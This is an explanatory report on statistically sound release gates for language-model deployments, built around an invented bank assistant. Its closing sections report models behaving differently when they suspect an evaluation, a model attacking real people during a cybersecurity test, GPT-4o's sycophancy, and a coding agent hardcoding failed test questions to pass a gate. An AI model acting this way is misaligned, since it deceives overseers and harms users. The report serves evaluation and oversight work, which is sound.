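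The pipeline also has ten-question versions of its tests for demonstrations and quick checks. De Jesus reports that a finance-expert prompt raised Sonnet's accuracy on one of these from 90% to 100%, a difference of one question, and rightly says that only full runs count as evidence for a review. However, the full set of hostile requests for the agent that drafts client updates also has only ten items. The gate blocks that agent for a single prohibited phrase, but a clean run on ten items rules out only failure rates above 26%.

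### ease.ml/ci and the reuse of test sets

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) began the formal treatment of this problem. It presents ease.ml/ci, a system that adds statistical guarantees to automated testing. A team writes its requirement as a short script, and the system calculates how many labelled examples the test needs, where a label is a person's record of the right answer. One script in the paper sets the condition `n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01`.

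The new model's accuracy, n, must exceed the old model's, o, by more than two percentage points, measured to within one point. The variable d is the share of predictions that differ between the two models. The result must be correct with a probability of 0.9999, and the team wants to test 32 models before it replaces the test set.

A setting called "mode" determines what happens when a result is too close to the limit to call. In "fp-free" mode the system rejects the model, which avoids false passes, and in "fn-free" mode it accepts the model, which avoids false blocks. Most of the teams that used the system to enforce a minimum accuracy wanted "fn-free" mode, so that it would stop only clearly bad models. A safety gate, however, should normally block a model when the result is in doubt.

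The number of labels comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. To measure an accuracy to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, a team needs

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of one percentage point ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) and a reliability of 0.9999 ($\delta = 0.0001$), this gives about 46,000 labels for one model. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of labels.

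Testing more models on the same examples takes more labels, and the increase depends on what the developers learn from the tests. If a team runs 32 tests and the developers never see the results, the team only has to divide the permitted error probability by 32. If the developers see each pass or fail, they can adjust the next model in response, and after enough attempts a model may pass because it happens to suit those examples. There are $2^{32}$ possible sequences of passes and failures over 32 tests, each of which could lead to different models, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

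| Use of the test set | Permitted error probability | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.0001 | about 46,000 |
| 32 models, results withheld from developers | 0.0001 / 32 | about 63,000 |
| 32 models, every result shown | 0.0001 / 2³² | about 157,000 |

Because the error probability is inside a logarithm, showing the results raises the number of labels needed only about two and a half times. Collecting a new test set for every model would take about two million labels.

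In a blog review of *Continuous integration of machine learning models with ease.ml/ci*, the reviewer asks how developers can improve a model without knowing whether it passed, and sees little use for withholding results except to guard releases. Even then, results are hard to withhold, because developers can see that a release has stopped. Renggli and colleagues propose a compromise that needs only the 63,000 labels. Developers see every result, but once a version passes, the team stops testing with that test set and can use it for development. This works well if passes are rare, but a team whose versions usually pass would need a new test set for almost every release.

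A suite like the bank's is far too small for these guarantees. With 200 cases in a group and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at almost nine percentage points for one version, and at 25 points after 32 visible results. These are worst-case figures. The inequality is loose when failures are rare, and few developers deliberately fit their models to a gate's results. The bank can still limit the problem with little effort by keeping some cases that engineers never see and replacing them regularly.

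A company can also mislead itself by choosing the threshold after seeing the scores. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in companies, avoids this in a test where an agent handles the cases it scores as safe and passes the rest to a human. The study fixes the threshold using one set of cases, then checks it on 375 others.

Renggli and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by using the fact that a new model usually agrees with the old one on most inputs. Where the models agree, neither can be more accurate, so only the disagreements need labels. Counting the disagreements requires no labels. If the models differ on at most 10% of inputs, about 2,200 labels are enough to compare their accuracy to within one percentage point at a reliability of 0.9999. Labeling would take about three hours at five seconds per label, or about 73 hours at the two minutes someone might need to judge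 a banking conversation.

They tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to identify emotions in text messages. The basic method would have needed 44,268 labelled messages. The improved method needed 4,713, fewer than the 5,509 the organisers had published. The system kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth, which had done better on the developers' own data but worse on the test data.

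Karlas, Interlandi and colleagues then built this kind of testing into existing development tools (*Building Continuous Integration Services for Machine Learning*, 2020). Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a group that includes several statisticians from the US Food and Drug Administration, found that the earlier correction for reuse is stricter than necessary (*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, 2022). It treats every possible sequence of results as a separate risk, although successive versions of a model tend to be similar. Their method accounts for this similarity, and when a version passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later tests. In their experiments, the method approved substantially more good updates and still kept bad approvals within the limit.

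### Comparing a new version with the current one

Comparing two versions by their overall scores takes many tests. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

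Comparing both versions case by case on the same cases is much more efficient. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for language models, and statisticians have used a test of this kind since the 1940s. Suppose the bank's old version fails ten of the 800 cases and the new one fails 20. If eight of those failures are on the same cases, the versions' results differ on 14 cases, and the new version does worse on 12 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new version would occur by chance 0.6% of the time. If they had no failures in common, their results would differ on 30 cases and the new version would do worse on 20, which would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The totals are the same in both situations, so a gate that stores only totals loses this information.

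*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) develops the idea into a full procedure for approving updates. If two versions act differently in 0.4% of conversations, the new one can't be more than 0.4 points worse, so a company that tolerates a decline of 0.5 points can approve it without any labels. In replays of past updates, the procedure approved 56% of the harmless ones this way. When it needed labels, it typically used 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample. The guarantee covers only outputs that are clearly the same or different. The bank could use it to check whether the assistant froze a card, but not to compare two pieces of written advice, which almost always differ in wording.

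Balachandran's guarantee also holds if the company checks the results continuously and stops as soon as they are clear. An ordinary statistical test loses its guarantee this way, because every extra look is another chance to be misled by luck. *PACE* (2026), a gate for agents that modify themselves, solves the problem with a betting game. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets part of it on each case where exactly one version is right. If it bets half, the stake grows by 50% when the new version wins and halves when it loses. If the new version is no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the gate can accept the new version as soon as the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row would be enough. If the cases run out first, the gate rejects the new version.

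*PACE* tests whether a new version is better, but a company whose provider is retiring the old one mostly needs to know that the new one is no worse. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) classifies the new version as better, worse, or the same within a set tolerance. A judge model predicts the result for every prompt, and people label a selection to correct its predictions. In the paper's simulations, labelling mainly the prompts where the judge had low confidence took more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. That approach rarely checks high-confidence predictions, so it has to allow for a single high-confidence mistake that could distort the estimate. The paper's own method checks those predictions more often and needed fewer labels overall.

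### Thresholds copied from past scores

Many teams set a threshold slightly below what their system already achieves. Before the study began, Maiorano's marketing assistant gave a source in 88–95% of the answers that needed one, so the threshold became 80%. This is a reasonable way to notice when something breaks and keep quality near its past level, but it doesn't show that the past level was safe. If the bank's current assistant gives harmful loan advice in 4% of cases, another version that does the same would pass a threshold based on that record.

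Maiorano describes his 95% safety threshold as near-zero tolerance with some allowance for borderline requests, and he suggests at least 99% for healthcare. The largest suite in the study had 133 cases of all kinds. Even if all of them had been safety tests and the assistant had passed every one, its true failure rate could still have been 2.2%, which is more than the 1% that a 99% threshold allows.

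*AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that uses both absolute and relative thresholds. A system earns the grade "Excellent" only if fewer than 0.1% of its responses break the benchmark's safety rules, a standard that no system met when the benchmark came out. The lower grades depend on how a system's violation rate compares with that of a reference system, and "Poor" means at least three times the reference rate. A relative grade helps a buyer compare products, but a company that wants to limit harm to its customers needs the absolute rate as well.

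Small declines can also add up when a company compares each version only with the one before it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In their simulations, simple approval rules regularly led to bio-creep. The rules that prevented it also compared each update with earlier approved versions and limited the total risk of bad approvals over time, and they blocked few useful updates. The bank could similarly keep the results of its first approved version and compare every later version with those too.

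### Whether the tests resemble real use

Every calculation so far assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, but hostile prompts are not such a sample. Kaur compared two well-known collections of hostile prompts with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. The hostile prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Passing every test built from such prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, because the failures may all come from kinds of questions the tests barely include. The prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

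Suppose two of 200 hostile prompts get the bank's assistant to freeze a card it shouldn't. The failure rate in the test is 1%, but the rate among ordinary customers could be close to zero, while an attacker who discovers one of the two wordings could use it repeatedly. The percentage also depends heavily on which prompts the testers chose to write. Kaur counts 100 prompts as one trial if the tester adjusts each one to the last reply, because the attempts aren't independent.

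The bank therefore needs two kinds of test, one using real conversations and one using hostile prompts. For the first, it draws a random sample of real conversations, removes the personal details, and replaces the sample as customers' questions change. The sample sizes and intervals above apply to these cases, but they don't account for errors by the judge that scores them. For hostile prompts, the bank treats each successful attack as a fault to fix, and doesn't read the pass rate as an estimate of how often customers will come to harm. Neither kind detects a harm that no test case covers.

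## Unreliable graders and outputs that vary between runs

Sample-size calculations assume that every score is correct and that a case that passes once will pass again. Both assumptions are usually reasonable for ordinary software, but neither holds for the invented bank's assistant. The judge model that grades part of the suite makes mistakes, and the assistant can handle the same request well on one run and badly on the next.

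### How a judge's errors move the threshold

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad answers it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers it flags. Missed bad answers lead to false passes, and mistaken flags lead to false blocks. A judge that flagged half of all bad answers and no acceptable ones would make a 4% failure rate look like 2%.

If a model truly fails a fraction $p$ of its cases, the judge will on average flag a fraction

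$$R = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relation to correct the threshold. If the company can tolerate a true failure rate of $\alpha$, the share of flagged answers has to stay below

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

Suppose the bank's judge flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, and the bank can tolerate a failure rate of 2%. The corrected threshold for the flag rate is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 6.7%. The judge would flag about 5% of a flawless model's answers, so only 1.7 percentage points separate a flawless model from one that just meets the bank's limit.

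Without the correction, the gate would block almost every version. If this judge scored all 200 answers in a group from a flawless version, it would wrongly flag about ten, and the version would stay within the bank's limit of two failures only 0.2% of the time.

### The cost of not knowing the judge's error rates

The bank has to estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Suppose people label 200 good answers and 20 bad ones, the judge then scores 10,000 new answers, and the bank accepts a 5% risk of passing a version that is exactly at the limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues lower the bar to allow for the uncertainty in all three samples:

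$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

Here $n_J$ is the number of judged answers, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people labelled. With the bank's figures, the bar falls from 6.7% to about 4.2%. A flawless model scores about 5%, so it would pass only about one time in four, when the human sample happened to overstate the judge's false positive rate.

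Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 good answers. The false positive rate estimated from them has a standard error of about 1.5 points, almost as large as the 1.7-point difference between a perfect model and a barely tolerable one. Judging more answers would hardly help, but with about 2,400 labelled good answers, the bank could pass a flawless model 95% of the time. If it knew the judge's error rates exactly, the bar would be 6.3% and a flawless model would almost always pass. The paper calls this difference in performance the "oracle gap".

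People could also label the new version's answers themselves instead of using the judge. If they checked 149 randomly chosen answers and found no failures, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 2%. This test takes fewer labels than the 220 used to check the judge, and a flawless version would always pass it.

Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for large samples. The judge-based test blocks fewer good models than direct labelling only if

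$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{p} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-p}\right]$$

For the bank, a version with a true failure rate of 1% gives a left side of 0.72 and a right side of about 5, so direct labelling is better. The judge would be better only if it mistakenly flagged fewer than about 0.45% of good answers. If the bank could tolerate a 25% failure rate and the version's true rate were 20%, the right side would be 0.38 and the same judge would be well worth using. Judges therefore help least with rare failures, which are mostly what safety gates are meant to catch.

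The paper's experiments fit this pattern. Its simulations set the tolerable failure rate at 25%. In tests on real data, two small language models sorted comments by toxicity and a third answered prompts from a safety dataset, with larger Llama models as judges. The corrected test kept wrong approvals to about 5%, and with a reliable judge it blocked fewer good models than direct labelling did. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually blocked even fewer good models. This method takes the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large set and on that sample. Unlike prediction-powered inference, the corrected test shows whether a judge misses failures or raises too many false alarms, which helps a team choose or repair a judge.

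Both methods assume that the human-labelled answers resemble the ones the judge will score. This is hard to ensure for a good model, because a version that fails 1% of the time produces only about two bad answers in 200. To get 20, the bank would have to take the rest from older versions or write them itself, and a judge that catches those faults might still miss a new kind. An average true positive rate can also hide differences between kinds of fault. For example, a judge might catch nearly every leaked account number but only half of the bad loan advice.

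For a suite of 800 cases, the easiest remedy is for people to read every flagged answer. Even if the judge scored the whole suite, it would flag about 40 good answers, and reading them would take 80 minutes at two minutes each. This review removes the false alarms but doesn't catch failures the judge missed, so the bank also needs to check a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

### Maiorano's comparison with human graders

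The marketing assistant's gate scored answers with fixed checks on factors such as speed, internal routing and citations. To compare its verdicts with human opinion, Maiorano took 60 test cases, 20 that the gate had failed and 40 that it had passed. Two people and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers without seeing the gate's verdicts.

The judge and the gate agreed on 63.3% of the cases. Given how often each rejected an answer, they would have agreed on 57.8% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect:

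$$\kappa = \frac{0.633 - 0.578}{1 - 0.578} \approx 0.13$$

Maiorano attributes the low figure to the gate and the judge checking for different faults. The gate failed 16 of the 20 cases for slowness and the other four for routing or measurement errors, none of which are visible in the text of an answer. The judge accepted 13 of these 20, so the explanation covers 13 of the 22 disagreements.

In the other nine cases, the gate passed answers that the judge rejected because they were cut short, invented product features, avoided the question or used the wrong language. Maiorano presents these as evidence that the two methods complement each other, which is a fair argument for using both. But if the judge was right, the gate let through nine bad answers out of 40. The sample also contains no answers that the gate failed for their content, so it can't show whether such rejections are sound.

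Whether the judge was right is hard to tell, because the two people often disagreed as well. The published agreement rates imply these numbers of rejections:

| Grader | Rejected among the 20 the gate failed | Rejected among the 40 the gate passed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 7 | 9 |
| First person | 6 | 6 |
| Second person | 2 | 4 |

The two people agreed on only four rejections, and their kappa was 0.36. If the first person's verdicts are correct, the judge caught eight of 12 bad answers and wrongly flagged 17% of the good ones. If the second person's are correct, it caught three of six and wrongly flagged 24%. The counts are small, but both false positive rates are several times the 5% that already made the bank's example difficult. A company should therefore check that its human graders agree on what counts as a failure before it uses their labels to calibrate a judge.

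### Why retries hide failures

Ordinary software has flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. *AgentAssay* cites research attributing 2–16% of test failures in large projects to flaky tests. The cause is often the test environment, such as a slow network, so engineers rerun the test and accept a pass.

With a language model, the variation often comes from the product itself. Huo and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to tell whether a failed run reflects a real defect, chance or a problem in the environment. Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly freezes a card in 20% of runs of one case, and the gate retries a failed case up to twice and accepts any pass. The case fails only if all three runs fail, and the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The gate would almost always pass this case, but customers don't get three attempts,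 so one in five would still have their card wrongly frozen.

A team can safely retry a run that produced no score, for example because the judge timed out, but it shouldn't retry a run because the score was bad.

Requiring every run to pass, as Song does for safety rules, has the opposite effect. The same case would fail 49% of the time over three runs. This is a sensible way to find unreliable behaviour, but the threshold has to change too. For a version that fails 0.5% of runs, the chance of passing one of the bank's groups drops from 92% to 42% if each case runs three times and every run must pass.

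### Repeated runs and inconclusive results

A better approach is to run a case many times and estimate how often it passes. *AgentAssay* calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. The case passes if the whole interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

If the threshold is 85%, a 90% pass rate over 50 runs (45 passes) is inconclusive, because the interval is about 79% to 96%. The same rate is still inconclusive over 100 runs. Over 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85%, so the case passes.

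The expense adds up quickly. *AgentAssay* estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model can cost $5–15, so 50 cases with 100 runs each would cost $25,000–75,000 for one check. It therefore uses a sequential test, a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the test has to decide whether a case passes at least 90% of the time or at most 80%. It keeps a running total that starts at zero:

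- each pass subtracts 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8
- each failure adds 0.693, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1
- the case passes if the total reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89

These limits correspond to a 5% risk of failing a case that meets the 90% standard and a 10% risk of passing one at 80%. Twenty passes or five failures in a row are enough to stop the test. If the true pass rate is exactly 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average. For a safety rule, the bank would want the risk of passing the worse version to be much lower than 10%, which moves the passing limit further away and requires more runs.

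*AgentAssay* measured how much its sequential test reduced the number of runs, using four models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks and repeating each comparison 25 times. The test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, or 78% fewer. But every run passed, so the test always stopped as soon as it had enough runs to pass a case. A model that sometimes failed would need more runs, and the paper elsewhere gives a more typical reduction of about 50%.

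The paper also compares "behavioral fingerprints", sets of numbers that describe an agent's behaviour, such as which tools it used, how many steps it took and how long its output was. This method reportedly detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass-fail testing detected none. The idea is promising because an agent can start behaving differently before it starts failing. However, nobody had introduced a regression for the tests to find, so the experiment can't distinguish useful detections from alarms about harmless variation.

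The largest reported saving, 100%, comes from analysing recorded runs instead of starting new ones. This can show whether past behaviour broke a rule, but it can't work for a gate on a new version, which has no recorded runs yet. *AgentAssay* itself states that comparing versions requires new runs of the new one.

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If a provider stores its answer to a request and returns it again, 50 runs may provide no more information than one. Using a judge also adds variation. *AgentAssay* recommends fixed checks where possible and otherwise averaging several judge runs. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

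*AgentAssay* reports an inconclusive result with exit code 2, which halts the pipeline unless the team has downgraded it to a warning. With that setting, a version could go live because the team had run too few tests to reach a verdict.

### Replaying recorded incidents

Repeated runs measure how often a failure happens, but engineers fixing a particular incident need to reproduce it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in an agent's run. A full replay returns the recorded result at each of these points, so the run repeats exactly without calling the model. In a "cut-point" replay, engineers run chosen points live with new code and take the rest from the recording.

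In one of the paper's incidents, an agent should have traded about $1,000 of stock, but the trading tool treated the figure as 1,000 shares and sold about $190,000 worth. The replay sends the recorded model request to a new version of the tool, which limits the value of a trade, and checks that the tool rejects the request. A test that also replayed the tool's response would return the recorded sale whether or not anyone had fixed the tool.

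Chawla and Koul tested six such incidents. In all six, the cut-point test failed the faulty code and passed both the fix and a harmless edit. They then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as altering a comparison or a number. The tests caught 51 of them. Of the rest, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and 31 changed only details that the tests don't check, such as a status label. None of the uncaught changes let the recorded unsafe action through again.

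These results show that the mechanism works on examples built for it. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and used simulated models throughout. Each recording also covers a single input. If someone raised the trading limit from $10,000 to $100,000, the replay would still pass because the tool would still refuse the recorded $190,000 sale, but the tool would now allow a $90,000 sale.

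A replay can't test a new model when the model's responses come from the recording. If the bank replays an incident in which the old version froze a card by mistake, it can check that the card tool now asks the customer to confirm, but not whether the new version would still try to freeze the card. To find that out, the bank has to run the new version live, and then the results vary between runs again. Such a replay can't test a new prompt either, because the recorded responses were generated with the old one.

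*Chronicle* raises an error if the new code makes more or fewer calls of a recorded type than the original run did, but not if it makes the same calls in a different order. If the order changes, it could return one customer's record in reply to a request about another, like the fixed-order stand-ins that Song warns against. Replay suits the quick gate before a merge, where it can check changes to tools and surrounding code on every commit without paying for model calls.

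### Running part of the suite

A team can also save time by running fewer cases. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its full suite has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. They used 287 past runs to design shorter versions of the suite and tested them on 287 later runs.

A random selection of 200 questions estimated the full pass rate with an average error of 1.79 percentage points. A fixed set of 200, chosen to range from easy to hard, reduced the error to 1.40 points. The most accurate method chose each question based on the answers so far and had an error of 1.03 points. The company nevertheless adopted the fixed sets because they are simpler to operate and let engineers compare the same questions across runs. The fixed set of 200 also worked on five other families of agents,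 with an average error of 1.47 points.

Reusing old results was less successful. This method skips questions that have nearly always passed or nearly always failed in recent runs and counts them as having the same result again. It still ran 69% of the questions on average, and its error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random selection of about the same size. It is also a poor choice for a safety gate, because the gate would stop running cases that have always passed and would miss any regressions in them.

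She and Lin measured how closely the short suites matched the full pass rate and how well they ranked the runs. They did not measure how often a gate would reach a different verdict, and they list missed regressions and false alarms at a threshold as future work. An error of 1.4 points can easily reverse the verdict on a version one point below the threshold, but it hardly matters for a version ten points above.

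Safety rules that allow only a few failures are even more sensitive. The bank's first new version failed five of 200 cases on unauthorised actions. If the gate had run a random 80 of the 200 cases and kept its limit of two failures, it would have blocked that version only about one time in three. Blocking on any failure would have caught it 92% of the time. But the bank considers a single failure in the full 200 acceptable, and this stricter rule would also have blocked 40% of versions with one. A fixed set of 80 would give the same result every time, but it would never run the other 120 cases.

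She and Lin recommend regular full runs to check the estimates, and reselecting the questions after any major change to the model, prompts or tools. For the bank, a new model version is a major change, so a short suite can't replace the full run before promotion.

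## What a passing result does and does not show

After a pass, the invented bank knows that one run of 800 cases produced no more recorded failures than its rule allows. To conclude that the new version is safe to release, it needs four more premises:

1. The suite covers the harms that matter.
2. Test conditions resemble live use.
3. The model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers.
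4. The gate's own software works.

The bank also needs to know that it is running the version it tested, which requires a different kind of evidence. If one of the premises is false, the release may still be safe, but the pass is weaker evidence that it is.

### A harm that no test covered

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

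The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model's training. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The offline evaluations, stored tests of skills such as maths and coding and of the model's personality, generally looked good. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, though more to track progress than to block launches.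 It had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, explicitly discouraged it.

Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update had good results, and OpenAI launched it despite these impressions, a decision it later described as wrong. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours.

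The gate had not malfunctioned, but none of the tests that could block the release measured the fault. Although the A/B test involved real users, it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers are good for people, so the favourable result was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

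OpenAI then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and made behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. This commitment is probably more important than the new evaluations, because testers may notice faults that nobody has named yet, whereas a sycophancy test will catch only sycophancy. It will also cause some false blocks, since a tester's sense that a model is "slightly off" is a vague standard.

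The bank can look for similar gaps by listing the test cases that check each rule in its policies. Any rule with no test cases is a gap like OpenAI's. This check won't find harms that the policies also leave out.

A pass is much weaker evidence that a version is acceptable if the test cases miss some kinds of fault. Suppose, as before, that one new version in five is bad, and that a suite of 200 cases passes about 6% of bad versions and 92% of acceptable ones. If the cases cover every fault, a pass lowers the chance that a version is bad from 20% to under 2%. But if half of the bad versions have a fault that no case covers, those versions pass as often as acceptable ones, and the chance after a pass is about 12%. Adding more cases of the same kinds hardly helps, because even a suite that caught every fault it covered would leave the chance at 11%.

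### Test conditions and live use

In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the infrastructure that serves the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

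Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal the faults, and the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice them. The faults were intermittent, and the complaints at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The service ran on three hardware platforms, so identical requests from two customers to the same model could run on different hardware.

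A gate like the bank's would often miss such a fault. Suppose 1% of requests go to a misconfigured server, which spoils a third of its answers. With 20,000 conversations a day, about 67 customers would get a bad answer each day. The bank's suite would produce fewer than three extra failures on average, spread over four groups that are each allowed two, so a version with no other faults would pass nearly nine times out of ten. If the staging copy used a different set of servers, the suite would not detect the fault. The nightly runs are more useful, provided that the bank adds up their results. Over a week they would produce about 19 extra failures, which would be hard to mistake for chance.

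Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes that affected the coding tool Claude Code and two related products. The company had fixed all three by April 20. The API, through which other companies send requests to the model, was not affected, so a gate that tested the model only through the API would not have detected the problems.

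One of the three changes was a limit on how much the model wrote. InfoQ (2026) reports that neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of the products caught any of the three changes, because the employees' conditions differed from the customers'. The bank could make the same mistake if its staff tried the assistant on test accounts with one card and no history, while its customers had joint accounts, old loans and three cards each.

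### What shadow tests and canary releases add

A shadow test uses real inputs, including questions that nobody at the bank thought to write, and it uses more of the live system than a staging environment does. However, the bank will normally score the outputs with the same rules and the same judge as in the suite, so the test won't detect kinds of harm that the suite doesn't cover. If no rule covers sycophancy, for example, running the new version on a million real conversations will not produce a single recorded failure for it.

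A canary release also shows how customers react, which can reveal a fault that no rule describes. A customer whose card stops working will phone the bank whether or not the test suite covers cards. But customers don't complain about a harm that they like or don't notice. OpenAI's A/B test was close to a canary release, and it mostly measured whether people were pleased.

Rare harms can also go undetected in a canary because too few people use it. Suppose the bank's new version gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, which would mean two cases a day after full release. A 5% canary handles 1,000 conversations a day, so the chance that the harm occurs at all over three days is about 26%. If the bank scores only a tenth of the conversations, the chance that it scores a harmful one is about 3%. The canary would have to run for 30 days to have a 95% chance of at least one harmful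 conversation.

Harms that take time to appear are even harder to catch. If the assistant tells a customer that repaying a fixed-rate loan early is free, the customer may not discover the charge until months after the canary ends. Emotional reliance on a chatbot, one of OpenAI's worries about the GPT-4o update, also builds over many conversations. The bank can run the canary longer, but it can't wait a year for every release. It can at least record which version handled each conversation, so that it can trace a late complaint to the release that caused it.

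A canary also limits harm only if the company can end it quickly. Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, describes teams that discovered during an incident that their "instant rollback" took 40 minutes and three approvals. Pandey recommends testing the rollback in advance, like any other part of the release.

### Models that recognise a test

Shadow tests may also help with a newer problem, that a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

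A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. In Anthropic's narrower measure, an investigator examines the model's internal states and a judge scores whether awareness of a test influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

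Both the size and the direction matter to a gate. Let $a$ be the share of test cases that the model treats as a test, $q$ its failure rate in those cases, and $p$ its failure rate when it believes the situation is real. The suite then measures

$$p_{\text{test}} = a\,q + (1-a)\,p$$

Suppose a version of the bank's assistant would wrongly freeze cards in 3% of real cases, but it recognises 40% of the test cases and makes no mistakes on those. Its failure rate in the test falls to 1.8%, and its chance of passing the group rises from about 6% to 30%.

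A good result deserves less trust if the model suspects a test, but a model can also behave worse because it believes that nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. In reruns of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For the bank, a wrong card freeze therefore counts as a failure even if the model wrote that the customer was probably fictional.

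A model's ability to recognise a test matters more for some faults than others. An assistant that misreads a table of fees will probably misread it in a test too, since knowing it is being tested does not give it the right figure. Recognition matters more where the model has a choice, such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool without asking, or follow an inconvenient policy. The bank can check for this by comparing similar requests in the suite and in the shadow test. If the new version freezes cards without permission noticeably more often in real conversations, the suite is either unrealistic or easy to recognise, and in both cases its pass rate overstates how well the model behaves in real use.

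### When an AI agent writes the change

Companies increasingly use AI agents to write the prompts and code that a gate tests. When five card-freeze cases fail, the bank's engineer might ask a coding agent to get the change through the gate. The agent could rewrite the tool's instructions so that the assistant always asks for confirmation before it freezes a card. Or it could copy the five failed questions into the prompt and forbid a freeze in reply to each. Either change would pass, but with the second, a customer who worded one of those questions differently could still have a card frozen.

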